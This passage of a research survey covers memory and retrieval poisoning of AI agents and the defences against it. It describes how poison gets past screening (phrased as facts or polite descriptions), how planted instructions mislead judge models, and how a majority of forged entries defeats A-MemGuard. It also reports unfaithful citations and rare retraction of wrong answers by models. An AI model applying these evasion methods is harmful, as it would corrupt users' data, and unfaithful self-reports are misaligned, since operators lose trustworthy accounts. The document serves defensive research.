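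Manipulating how an agent forms its memory can sometimes cause bad behaviour without leaving any false record to find. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) built 1,016 pairs of cases in which an agent forms its memory under clean or manipulated conditions. Some manipulations falsify what the agent learns from, but others use only genuine experiences, changing either which ones the agent keeps from a fixed pool or the order in which it merges them. Across six models, both of these changes could produce bad behaviour, although the effect of order depended on how the memory system merged experiences. The researchers counted only questions that the agent handled properly both without memory and with clean memory, so the results show that an agent can be vulnerable, but not how often this happens in practice.

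For example, a purchasing agent might skip the certificate check on ten orders and have trouble with five. If it keeps only the records of the five that went well, it may conclude that the check is unnecessary. Each of those records is accurate, so deleting any one of them doesn't correct the conclusion. The operator has to derive the rule again from all ten records, which is possible only if the agent archived the five it dropped.

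### Why screening lets some poison through

Detectors built for prompt injection catch only some poison before the agent stores it. They look for text that resembles a command, and some poison, such as a forged certificate, contains none. The most accurate detector that Dash and colleagues tested, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable patterns but 42% of those that read like ordinary facts or past experience. Retraining or adapting the detectors for memory poisoning helped little. In tests by Torres and colleagues, the same method caught 85% of GhostWriter messages written as orders but only 6% of those written as polite descriptions.

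Torres and colleagues therefore designed AM-Sentry, which screens candidate memories by what they could do and who sent them. In its strictest form, a language model scores each candidate on seven points, including the trustworthiness of the source and any conflict with existing memories. Fixed rules turn the scores into a decision, and a second model checks whether the message has manipulated the first. A separate screen checks memories when the agent retrieves them. The strictest storage policy alone let through an average of 15% of the poison with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the retrieval screen reduced average attack success to below 12% for those three models and to 20% for Llama, with little loss of usefulness.

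That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each message had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 20 messages would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The researchers also tested only attackers who did not know about the defence. AM-Sentry could still help with recovery, because its two stricter policies can label stored memories with their source type and estimated risk, which would give investigators a starting point.

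However, such labels can be wrong. Sunil and colleagues tested a defence that gives each candidate memory a trust score, based partly on a language model's own assessment. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidates, which kept the memory safe but empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 candidates, 54 of them poisoned, and gave them all a perfect score, so an operator could not have used the scores to find the poisoned ones later.

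*A-MemGuard* instead compares the reasoning that several related memories lead to and flags the one that disagrees. It stores the failures it detects as separate lessons, which the agent consults before acting. Its developers report that it cuts attack success by more than 95%. But *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that defeats it by adding consistent forged entries until they form the majority, even though these entries, like the register that copied A's certificate, are not independent evidence.

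## Forensic experiments: finding the poisoned source behind a wrong answer

People often discover poisoned text that got past screening when it causes a wrong answer. For example, a user asks a company's assistant who runs OpenAI, is told "Tim Cook" and reports the error. The investigator then has the question, the wrong answer and a knowledge base of perhaps several million texts, of which an attacker may have planted five.

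A planted text can affect an answer only if the search software copies it into the context window, so it has to rank near the top of the results for that question. Investigators can therefore start with the highest-ranking texts and leave most of the collection unread.

### Retrieve, judge, remove, repeat

RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, does this in a loop:

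1. Retrieve the K texts that best match the reported question. K was 5 in the experiments.
2. Give a language model the question, the wrong answer and one of the texts, and have it judge whether the text tries to induce that answer. Do this for each text.
3. Remove the texts that the model judged to be poisoned, and retrieve again from the rest.
4. Stop when the model has cleared K texts.

The loop matters because removing some planted texts can bring others into the top five. Suppose an attacker planted 12 texts and the judge makes no mistakes. The first two rounds remove five texts each, the third removes the last two, and the fourth returns only sound texts.

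The prompt tells the judge to ignore its own knowledge and whether the text or the answer is true. This keeps the judge focused on what led to the answer, but it also prevents the judge from distinguishing a forgery from an honest mistake. If supplier A lost its certification last year, an old register entry supports the wrong answer just as the forged certificate does, and both get the same label. The operator would be right to stop using the old entry for current questions but wrong to conclude that someone had attacked the register.

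Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on Natural Questions (real Google searches), MS-MARCO (Bing searches) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). They planted five texts per question, using two versions of PoisonedRAG and an attack that injects instructions, and collected 50 wrong answers for each attack on each dataset. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the sound ones. A trace checks about five sound texts, so at the 2.7% rate an operator would lose roughly one sound text for every seven wrong answers investigated.

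Simpler methods did worse. One flags texts with high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns their wording a low probability. It missed every planted text on Natural Questions. Another method, which has the answering model explain which texts it used, missed between 17% and 33% of the PoisonedRAG texts.

Removing the flagged texts cut the attacks' success rate from 100% to between 0% and 12%, but the system then answered only 40% to 84% of questions correctly. In the remaining cases it gave a different wrong answer or none. The researchers raised accuracy to at least 96% by adding a short text with the right answer and instructing the model to prefer texts with a special marker. This fix requires someone to know the right answer, and an attacker who learned the marker could presumably use it too.

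### Scoring each text's responsibility

Several of the same researchers later found a serious weakness in RAGForensics. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tests it on attacks whose planted texts make the system refuse to answer. The table compares the results of RAGForensics on Natural Questions with those of RAGOrigin, the new system the paper proposes.

| Attack | Effect on the answer | Planted texts RAGForensics missed | Planted texts RAGOrigin missed | Attack success after removing what RAGForensics flagged |
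|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (both versions) | False answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LIAR | False answer | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Jamming | Refusal | 61% | 0% | 68% |
| BadRAG | Refusal | 79% | 0% | 78% |
| Phantom | Refusal | 79% | 0% | 90% |
| AgentPoison | Refusal | 80% | 0% | 93% |

The researchers' explanation is that instructions inside these texts also mislead the judge. The judge is exposed to those instructions because it reads each text to decide whether the text is poisoned.

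RAGOrigin first sets how far down the search results to look, rather than having a model give a verdict on each text. It splits the ranked texts into blocks of five and has a model answer the question from each block alone. It stops when half of the blocks it has tried don't reproduce the wrong answer. If the first two blocks reproduce it and the next two don't, RAGOrigin stops after four blocks, with 20 candidate texts.

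Each candidate *u* then gets three scores:

- ES(*u*), the similarity between the text and the question according to the search software.
- SC(*u*), the average log probability that a small language model assigns to the words of the question after reading the text. It is high when the text is closely related to the question.
- GC(*u*), the average log probability that the same model assigns to the wrong answer after reading the text and the question. It is high when the text makes the wrong answer likely.

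The three scores are on different scales, so the system standardises each one to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among the candidates. The responsibility score is their average:

RS(*u*) = (ES(*u*) + SC(*u*) + GC(*u*)) / 3

Finally, a clustering algorithm divides the candidates into two groups by score, and the system labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned. Nobody has to choose a threshold or know how many texts the attacker planted.

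The main tests covered nine attacks on five datasets of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts each, with 100 wrong answers for each attack on each dataset. RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the sound texts and missed fewer than 1% of the planted ones. It also remained effective on Natural Questions when the attacker knew how it worked and padded the planted texts with harmless material or with text optimised to lower the scores. A trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight data-centre GPUs, slightly longer than answering a question, and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees. Zhang and colleagues report similar costs for RAGForensics.

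The clustering step divides the candidates into two groups whether or not an attack took place, so a flagged group isn't evidence of an attack. It can also miss poisoned texts if every candidate is poisoned. When the researchers limited the search to the top five texts, the system missed 48% of the poisoned texts from one version of PoisonedRAG and 80% of those from Phantom, probably because it was splitting a group of mostly poisoned texts. The wider search works partly because it brings in clean texts for comparison.

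### Tracing a wrong answer to a phrase

A planted claim may take up one sentence of an otherwise accurate passage, so deleting the whole passage also removes accurate information. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) present RAGCharacter, which tries to find the exact characters responsible for a wrong answer.

During normal operation, the software logs the full prompt, the answer, and each retrieved passage with its position in the prompt. After someone flags an answer, the software hides parts of the logged prompt and reruns the model to see whether the wrong answer goes away.

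Cui and Liu illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The prompt contains three passages: one that correctly names Canberra, one that says Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and a fake reference note that names Sydney as the capital. The model answers "Sydney". As a shortcut, the system first hides "Sydney" in the highest-ranked passage that contains it. That is the second passage, which is accurate, so hiding the word there may not help. The system then hides whole passages one at a time and finds that hiding the note affects the answer most. Within the note, it tests single sentences, then shorter phrases, and repeatedly halves the phrase with the most effect to find the smallest piece that still affects the answer.

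The output includes two pieces of text, which may differ: the part of the passage that appears to support the wrong answer, for the investigator's report, and the smallest piece whose removal stopped the error. Hiding one word might be enough to stop a false sentence from causing the error, but an operator who deleted only that word would leave most of the planted claim in the knowledge base.

The researchers tested five attacks on six models and measured accuracy with a character-level F1 score, which is 1 if the system marks exactly the planted characters and lower if it marks too many or too few. Averaged over the models, RAGCharacter scored between 0.86 and 0.98 on Natural Questions, depending on the attack, and between 0.69 and 0.96 on MS-MARCO. On MS-MARCO, up to 23% of the characters it marked were not part of the planted text. RAGForensics scored between 0.03 and 0.14 on Natural Questions,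 but it marks whole passages, so its low scores mainly reflect that it was built for a coarser task.

The scores cover only errors that match a planted answer. On MS-MARCO, between 29% and 48% of the answers from the model Gemma matched none of the planted claims, so the researchers left them out. GPT-5-mini mostly declined to answer, and at most about 10% of its responses counted as traceable errors. Cui and Liu also acknowledge that the method uses the wording of the wrong answer to decide where to search, which may favour attacks that state the false answer outright. A forged certificate that leads an agent to prefer A without using the word "preferred" would probably be harder to trace.

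The amount of computation depends on how many times the system runs the model. The shortcut often needs only one extra run. If it fails, the default limits allow tests of 5 passages, 5 sentences and 12 phrases, followed by 6 halvings. That is nearly 30 runs, and the system can go through the procedure three times if the error persists.

### Rerunning an agent without one of its memories

An agent's memory is usually much smaller than a knowledge base, but its records influence one another. *MemAudit*, by Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), combines two kinds of evidence to look for poisoned records in such a memory.

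One is a causal estimate. For each record *m* that the agent retrieved before a harmful output, the system removes *m*, runs the agent again and measures how much less harmful the new output is:

influence(*m*) = harm(original output) − harm(output without *m*)

Suppose the agent orders from A because of the record "A is certified". If the agent stops ordering from A when the system removes that record, the record's influence is high. But if the store also holds the summary "A passed certification", made from the same forged document, removing either record alone leaves the other in place. The agent still orders from A, and both records get an influence near zero. Agents often store several versions of a claim, so this could be common. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the causal score may be less effective when several records support the harmful output.

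The other kind of evidence is contradiction. A language model trained to recognise contradictions compares records on similar subjects, and a record scores higher the more it conflicts with the others. The researchers expect sound records to agree with one another and poisoned ones to stand out. However, a contradiction doesn't show which record is wrong. If the store contains one honest note that A's certificate is forged and five records that say A is certified, the honest note has the most conflicts and so scores highest.

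The system puts both scores on a common scale and combines them, giving the causal estimate a weight of 0.6 and the contradiction score a weight of 0.4. It then removes the highest-ranked records.

The researchers tested it on MINJA, the attack that uses ordinary queries to make an agent write false records. Poisoned records made up 20% of the memory in a question-answering task and 15% in tests of the RAP agent.

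| Task | Model | Attack success before | After removing random records | After removing the most contradictory records | After MemAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | GPT-4o | 70% | 74% | 58% | 0% |
| Question answering | GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 49% | 58% | 0% |
| Question answering | DeepSeek | 70% | 70% | 77% | 10% |
| RAP | GPT-4o | 83% | 87% | 78% | 0% |
| RAP | GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 82% | 68% | 0% |
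| RAP | DeepSeek | 80% | 78% | 79% | 0% |

Every method removed the same number of records, so MemAudit's better result didn't come from deleting more. In the question-answering task, an attack succeeds if the agent gets the attacked question wrong, so a 0% success rate means the agent answered all of those questions correctly. This is better than RAGForensics achieved by deletion alone, though the tasks and attacks differed.

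The tests have an important gap because the researchers checked the repaired agent on the same tasks they had used to collect the harmful outputs. A poisoned record that had no effect on those tasks could have stayed in memory without changing the result. Tan and colleagues note that the method also reaches a limit as poison makes up more of the store.

The causal estimate needs one run per retrieved record for each harmful output. Auditing 20 bad answers that each drew on five records would take 100 runs, plus the comparisons between records. If the agent places orders or sends emails, the operator would also have to make sure the reruns don't repeat those actions.

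### When an attack looks like a model error

A model may give a wrong answer without any attack, because it learned a false claim in training or misread a genuine document. In the RAGForensics study, Zhang and colleagues propose checking for this by removing the texts that the trace flagged and asking the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, they conclude that poisoning didn't cause it.

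This rule fails when the trace misses the poison. If an operator removed everything that RAGForensics flagged in the Phantom attack on Natural Questions, the attack would still succeed 90% of the time, and an operator following the rule would wrongly attribute each resulting refusal to the model.

Even if the trace finds every planted document, an agent with memory can still repeat the wrong answer. With the forged certificate gone, the agent's own note that A is the preferred supplier can produce the same answer, and under the rule the model is then at fault. The operator might switch to another model or rewrite the system prompt, but the agent would still read the same note.

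A more informative check is to repeat the question with the agent's memory switched off, and then with the documents removed as well. If switching off the memory changes the answer, the fault is probably in the memory. If the answer stays the same without either, the model's training is a more likely explanation.

Logs of tool calls can also help if the model has to call a tool to search its memory, as in OpenClaw. HERMES loads its memory automatically, so the log might contain no suspicious tool call before a bad order caused by a poisoned memory, and an investigator with only the log could easily blame the model.

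### From the source to its consequences

All four methods start from a known bad output, so they can't find poison until someone notices an error it caused. They also rely on honest reports. Someone who falsely reported a correct answer as wrong could lead the system to flag the sound texts that support it.

These methods differ in the records they need. RAGCharacter requires the exact prompt from the time of the error. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin repeat the search, and MemAudit can do so if nobody logged which memories the agent retrieved. Repeating the search gives the same results only if the store hasn't changed, which is doubtful for an agent that writes to its memory every day. If routine upkeep has merged the planted record into a summary, the search can find only the summary. If the attacker has since replaced the forged web page with a harmless one, the search may return only the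 harmless page.

Even a successful trace doesn't show what the agent derived from the source. Suppose the reported error is the agent's answer to "Which supplier should we use?" The closest match in its store is its own note, "A is the preferred supplier", so a trace would probably flag that note. The forged document is about certification and may not rank in the top five for this question, so the trace could stop at the note and miss the forgery.

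A trace that starts from "Is A certified?" has the opposite problem. It is likely to find the forged document and the record "A is certified" but miss the preference and the order, because neither answers the question. Running both traces might find all the relevant records, but it would not show which came from which, so the operator would still have no derivation graph.

The low error rates above therefore don't measure how well these methods find conclusions derived from poisoned texts. In the three studies of document collections, the researchers planted texts and counted how many of them, or how much of their wording, each method found. No agent had written summaries or rules based on those texts. Yang and colleagues found that copies of the poison are common in agents with memory.

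An operator could trace each error as it appeared and eventually remove most of the copies, but each copy would have to cause a visible mistake before it was found. A rule to skip the certificate check for A might go unused for months before the agent applied it to an expensive order. To find the rule before then, the operator needs to know what the agent relied on when writing it. If the software kept no record of that, the operator can only ask the model or test its behaviour.

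## Self-report experiments: whether a model can say what its conclusions rest on

The easiest way to learn what a conclusion rests on is to ask the model, and many systems already do this by having the model cite its sources. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents). A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model actually used the source to produce it. For example, a model that knows Germany's capital from training can write the answer and then cite any document that agrees. That citation is enough for a reader checking the fact, but an operator cleaning up after a forgery needs faithful citations to find which statements the model based on it.

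### Citations that move

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citations can be shifted from one source to another. They gave a model a question and five retrieved passages, and required one citation at the end of each sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from an answer into a passage the model had not cited for it, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker, citing an article about Ledger. After they added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still among the passages.

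With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the citation moved in 9% to 15% of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better, in an experiment that could have detected a change of about 7 percentage points. These models are small, and the rate at which a planted phrase redirects citations may differ from the rate at which ordinary citations are unfaithful. The result is still a warning for investigators, because a model could cite a sound document that happens to share wording with a conclusion instead of the forged one.

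Research on model internals suggests why this happens. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) found that whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cites a document depends heavily on the document and the question naming the same things. *OmniTrace* (2026) compared the passages a model cited with an equal number picked by an outside tracing method. Hiding the traced passages affected the output 1.7 times as much as hiding the cited ones. When the same model had to cite moments in an audio recording, 32 of the 120 responses that gave a time span repeated the example span from the instructions.

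A citation list can also match the expected evidence exactly and still be a poor guide to what the answer depends on. In one case from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model correctly answered that Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and it cited exactly the two documents that the test marked as evidence. The researchers then removed the ten retrieved documents one at a time. Removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the citations, while removing one of the cited documents made little difference.

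### PolyGraph's support labels

In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary tests PolyGraph, a system that has the model cite a source and also say whether its conclusion would still hold without that source. An operator can't tell this from a citation alone.

PolyGraph works on a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them, which an agent builds from documents and uses as memory. A language model extracts simple claims from each document, decides which names refer to the same thing (a merge), and writes summaries of groups of related entities. Fixed logical rules derive further relations from the claims and merges. The main test used 300 abstracts of cancer research, 61 of them from retracted papers. Claude Sonnet turned them into 2,784 claims, 165 merges and 59 summaries, and the rules added 21,373 relations, for 24,381 stored items.

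Each item has a support label like de Kleer's, which lists sets of source statements that are each sufficient to support the item. When source statements are deleted, the item is kept if at least one of its sets is untouched. The software stores at most eight sets per item, preferring the smallest. This limit can cause an unnecessary deletion, but it can't keep an item that should be deleted.

Suppose the factory's agent decides that "A Components" and "A Ltd" are the same company. It has three relevant statements:

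- d: the forged document gives both names for one address.
- r: the public register lists A Components under a company number.
- i: an old invoice lists A Ltd under the same number.

The document alone is enough to support the merge, and so are the register and the invoice together, so the label is {{d}, {r, i}}. When the operator deletes d, the set {r, i} still supports the merge, so it stays. If the invoice also turns out to be forged, neither set is complete and the merge is removed. This calculation took between 1 and 21 milliseconds on the whole graph and needed no further calls to the model. Writing the labels cost about $0.30 at list prices.

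The label may still be wrong. For example, the model may have written {r, i} because it looked like a plausible alternative, even though the model would never have merged the two names without the forged document.

### Checking the labels by deletion

Choudhary checks the labels with an audit that removes the deleted evidence, shows the model its earlier conclusion and what is left, and asks whether it would still reach that conclusion. The model gets five independent tries. An item counts as alive if the model reaches the conclusion at least four times, and as dead if it does so at most once. Items in between are undecided and left out of the scores.

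The audit covered two deletions. One removed everything from the 61 retracted papers, and the other removed every statement that used one type of relation, as if someone had found that relation unsound. Choudhary left the rule-derived relations out of the scores because software can recompute them exactly.

| Deletion | Items | Decided by the audit | Label agreed with the audit | Label wrongly kept the item | Label wrongly removed the item |
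|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retracted papers | Merges | 19 | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| Retracted papers | Summaries | 6 | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Unsound relation | Merges | 26 | 85% | 12% | 4% |
| Unsound relation | Summaries | 22 | 36% | 64% | 0% |

Most of the errors kept content that had lost its support. For example, the label of a summary about the gene AIM2 listed a set of evidence unaffected by the retraction, but the model failed all five attempts to reproduce the summary. These errors are worse for recovery than wrongly removing content, because the agent keeps using the item and nobody has a reason to check it.

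The samples are small, and the 33% is only two summaries out of six. To get more cases, Choudhary ran ten further deletions, each removing a random tenth of the papers. Labels then wrongly kept 18% of 238 merges and 41% of 109 summaries. So the gap between merges and summaries looks real, but the two-thirds figure is probably too high for a typical deletion. The rate also varied with the model and the documents. When Claude Opus built the graph, labels wrongly kept only 8% of the summaries after the retraction. On a graph of 150 US Supreme Court opinions, they wrongly kept 88% after one of the deletions. An operator would have to run the audit on their own system to know which labels to trust.

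The audit can also miss sources that the model left out of a label, because it examines an item only if the item's label mentions something deleted. If the model relied on a retracted paper but didn't list it, the item can pass unchecked. The agreement rates therefore show how often the listed alternatives really suffice, but not how often the model omitted a source.

### One label per sentence

Much of the trouble with summaries came from the form of the label. The model was prompted to list the facts behind each sentence, but the software treated each set of facts as enough to support the whole summary. For example, in the summary "A is certified. A offers the lowest price," the register (r) supports the first sentence and the forged document (d) supports the second, so the label is {{r}, {d}}. After the operator deletes d, the set {r} remains, so the software keeps both sentences even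 though nothing supports the price any more.

Choudhary tried two other forms on the same groups of entities. When the prompt asked only for sets that support an entire summary, no label resulted in a summary being wrongly kept. But the labels were almost useless, because nearly all of them resulted in the summary being deleted whenever the deletion affected it at all.

Labeling each sentence separately worked better. These labels agreed with the audit on all 61 decided sentences after the retraction and on 88% of 121 after the other deletion. Removing only the sentences that failed the audit preserved part of 33 of the 35 affected summaries.

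The new prompt also led the model to write 857 sentences averaging 7 words, compared with 181 averaging 16 before. Of the new sentences, 548 rested on a single source statement. Naming the source of a sentence that restates one fact is much easier than explaining a judgement that draws on many. The result is a good reason to have agents store short, separate claims. It is weaker evidence that a model can say what a conclusion such as "A is the preferred supplier" rests on, since that may depend on price, delivery times and certification together and can't be split up in the same way.

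### What the labels do for search results

To measure the practical effect, Choudhary ran 300 keyword searches on the graph and counted a search as contaminated if any of its top ten results was dead according to the audit.

| Clean-up | Contaminated searches, retracted papers | Contaminated searches, unsound relation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 36.8% |
| Delete only the extracted claims, as current systems do | 28.0% | 36.8% |
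| Follow all the labels | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Follow the labels for everything except summaries, and delete every affected summary | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The second row confirms that deleting a source's own statements leaves most of the damage in place. It is less clear how much of the later improvement came from honest self-report. Following all the labels worked well even though most summary labels were wrong, probably because there were only 59 summaries. Nearly nine-tenths of the stored items were relations derived by fixed rules, and the software can work out their dependencies exactly once it has the claims and merges.

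A cruder policy reduced contaminated searches further, to zero, by deleting every item with any deleted source among its recorded sources, whatever alternatives the model had listed. This lowered recall, the share of sound results that the searches returned, by up to 1.6 percentage points. The alternatives in the labels therefore saved a little sound knowledge on this corpus. They would be more useful in a store where many conclusions have several independent sources.

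### Why rebuilding and comparing fails

Rebuilding the graph without the bad source, instead of relying on the model's account, may not show what that source changed, because even builds from identical papers can differ widely. Choudhary built the graph twice from the same 300 abstracts, and once more without the 61 retracted ones. The two builds from identical papers differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed 6,248.

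The deletion's effect is presumably smaller because the third build could reuse stored answers wherever its prompts matched those of the first. A language model's output is partly random, and the two builds from identical papers had no summaries in common. An operator who rebuilt everything from scratch would see changes from both the deletion and this randomness. Most would be unrelated to the deletion, and the operator couldn't identify the ones it caused.

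This is a problem with random sampling, and Choudhary notes that the comparison would be exact for a system that always gives the same output for the same input. A rebuilt graph may also be usable, but it can't show which old conclusions depended on the bad source. The operator needs to know that if the agent has already acted on those conclusions.

An accident during the study shows another risk of rebuilding. The software saved a usage-limit message as the model's answer and reused it for 1,123 prompts. Two builds came out empty. Without a check for empty graphs, one of them would have been used as the comparison build, and the result would have looked like total disagreement.

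### What the model would still say and what the sources support

In Choudhary's terms, the audit measures whether an item is live (the model would still produce it), not whether it is grounded (the remaining sources support it). A claim the model learned in training could therefore pass all five tries even if nothing in the store supports it.

A further test suggests that this happens. Choudhary suspected that seeing its earlier conclusion would encourage the model to repeat it, and so reran the audit without showing the conclusion. This made little difference for summaries. For merges, the model reached the earlier conclusion more often, and the share of labels that had apparently removed a sound merge rose from 11% to 26% for the retraction and from 4% to 22% for the other deletion. The model was asked only whether two names meant the same thing, and it seems to have relied on how similar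 the names looked and on what it already knew.

Repeating the audit with Claude Opus changed few verdicts, but Opus comes from the same company and may well have the same background knowledge. People could measure support directly by reading the surviving sources and judging each item. Choudhary says this is feasible at the size of the study but has not done it.

### Sources that the model leaves out

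To count the sources missing from a model's account, researchers have to know the true dependencies. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) know them because they generated the world their agents work in. In one example, an assistant checks and publishes software. A library passes its check only if the components it uses pass, and these may depend on a signing key. Weeks later, someone mentions that the key has been revoked, without naming the library. The researchers' memory system, Tether, has a model record what each passed check depends on, so that Tether can withdraw the result when something it depends on, directly or indirectly, fails.

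The model recorded 2,574 of 2,578 links when the user stated the dependency in the same message that asked for the check. It recorded 84% when the dependency came in a separate session before the check, and 66% when it came afterwards. All its errors in these split cases were omissions; it invented no links. The agent published 1 of 370 faulty items when the recorded chain was complete, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

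These numbers come from GPT-6 Luna. A smaller open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, missed 7% of the links even when the user stated them alongside the check. It also failed to record many of the failures, and the agent then published 30% of the items that a failure elsewhere had made faulty.

The task was easier than PolyGraph's because the pasted records spelled out every dependency and the model only had to copy it. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the model could infer dependencies. Even so, a model that can list sources almost perfectly when they are in front of it lost a third of the links when it had to attach them to an older record. An agent asked about a conclusion it reached months ago is in an even worse position, unless it recorded its reasons at the time.

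### Tracking influence from outside

The alternative to relying on the agent's own account is to trace the influence from its logs. Security researchers have long traced influence in ordinary programs with taint tracking, which marks data from untrusted sources and follows the mark through the computer's memory. This method fails when a language model rewrites the data, because the new text doesn't carry the mark.

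*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to agents. Its system, NeuroTaint, logs what enters the agent from outside, what the agent writes to memory and what it later retrieves. When the agent takes a sensitive action, such as sending an email, NeuroTaint traces back to the outside sources that could have reached the action. It compares each source with the action's content, looking first for an exact match for a marker it had added to the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning.

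A source can influence an action without leaving such traces. For example, the forged certificate may have led the agent to order from A even though the order repeats nothing from the certificate. In such cases, NeuroTaint replaces the suspect source in the agent's history with a neutral placeholder, gives the edited history to a language model, and asks whether the agent would still have taken the action.

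The researchers built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios on 20 widely used agent frameworks, to test NeuroTaint. Outside content influences the action in half of the scenarios and is present but unconnected to the action in the rest. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, an earlier system that relies mainly on whether a path leads from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool.

| Scenarios | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
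|---|---|---|---|
| All with real influence | 200 | 187 | 108 |
| Of these, influence with no shared content | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Of these, influence across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| All without influence | 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Of these, same topic but no influence | 14 | 14 | 9 |

NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 cases without shared content, which is impressive because a text search would miss them all. But in those cases it relies on one model to predict what an agent would have done and to rate its own confidence in that prediction. NeuroTaint also replaces sources one at a time, so, like MemAudit, it could miss the influence of both the forged certificate and an honest register if either alone would have led the agent to the same conclusion.

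The false-alarm rate may be too favourable. Cai and colleagues report that "safe-control policies" used a similarity threshold of 0.95, compared with 0.60 for ordinary comparisons. If these policies applied to the scenarios without influence, as the name suggests, the system was less likely to raise an alarm in the cases where any alarm would be false. An operator could not set the threshold that way, because nobody knows in advance which cases are harmless. The labels also describe what each scenario was designed to do, even if the agent did something else. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, the share of positive scenarios that NeuroTaint flagged fell to 55%, partly because the agent refused some of the actions. The survey of agent records by Wang and colleagues lists both NeuroTaint and FIDES as not peer reviewed. NeuroTaint's marks also lack cryptographic protection, as *MemLineage* points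 out, so anyone who can write to the memory could change them.

The last row is the most troubling for recovery, because NeuroTaint flagged all 14 cases in which the source and the action only shared a topic. The honest register is on the same topic as the forged certificate, so NeuroTaint would probably flag a conclusion drawn only from the register as coming from the forgery. An operator who deleted everything it flagged would lose the independently supported conclusions.

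Support labels and outside tracking are useful together because they err in different ways. The tracker can detect a source that the model left out of its label, but it can't identify an alternative source, as a label can. If the tracker links a conclusion to the forged document and the label doesn't mention that document, the operator should check the conclusion by hand, because a clean-up based on labels would leave it unchanged and Choudhary's audit wouldn't cover it.

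## Behavioural tests: whether models withdraw conclusions that have lost their support

People often keep using a claim after learning that it was false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a 1994 study, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet had held paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Readers who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain the fire.

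An agent can fail in a similar way even if its operator has traced everything that depends on a bad source, because the operator may still rely on the model to withdraw the affected conclusions. For example, the operator might tell the model that supplier A's certificate is a forgery and list the orders that relied on it. The model then has to suspend those orders and leave the others alone.

### Taking back an answer

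*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) found that models rarely take back their own mistakes. The study asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. It then used only the wrong answers that the model could recognise as wrong when asked separately, such as "Hillary Clinton" from a model that knew she was born elsewhere. When the models continued writing after such an answer, they took it back in 1.5% to 26% of cases, depending on the model and the questions.

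Yang and Jia also trained a simple classifier to read from a model's internal activations whether the model treated its answer as correct. The classifier's output predicted whether the model would retract the answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Pushing the activations towards "incorrect" made the models retract over 70% of their answers, including correct ones. The study left out reasoning models, which often correct themselves as they work through a problem.

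In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), every model on average became more confident in a hypothesis after supporting evidence and less confident after refuting evidence. But learning that evidence was forged may only remove support for a claim without refuting it, and small models seem to handle this kind of change less well.

*DeltaLogic* (2026) tests whether models revise their conclusions by changing one premise of a logic problem and asking the question again. Qwen3-1.7B answered 67% of 30 problems correctly at first but only 47% after the change. It was right every time the change added support for the conclusion, so its errors after the change came from other cases, such as those where the conclusion lost support or a new fact overturned it. A smaller model abstained on every changed problem, which was the correct response for 40% of them.

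### NAQD-Env

*NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) tests withdrawal on plans with several actions. Suppose an agent has prepared three orders. The brake parts order relies on supplier A's certificate, the screws order can rely on either that certificate or a genuine register entry, and the paint order goes to another supplier. If the certificate fails, the agent should suspend the brake parts order and go ahead with the other two. An agent asked to clean its own memory would need the same ability.

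The prompt lists the premises, whether each one held at the start, which premises each action needs, any alternatives, and the events so far, so the model doesn't have to discover any dependencies. It also contains the full policy, with a worked example of every option. At each step, the model has eight options for every action: go ahead, withdraw it, resume it after a withdrawal, decline it, narrow it (carry out only a safe part), verify the evidence, ask for permission, or refer the matter to someone else. A program computes the correct choices, and nothing is actually ordered or sent.

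The scenarios use eleven patterns of dependency. The last column of the table gives the share of correct choices, as a range across the three models tested.

| Pattern | What the model has to work out | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| One premise per action | Withdraw only the action that lost its premise | 44–49% |
| Shared premise | Withdraw every action that needs it and no others | 36–42% |
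| Chain | Follow the failure through two to four links | 48–60% |
| Two premises needed together | Block the action if either fails | 52–56% |
| Copies of one report | Reject them all, since their agreement adds nothing | 34–42% |
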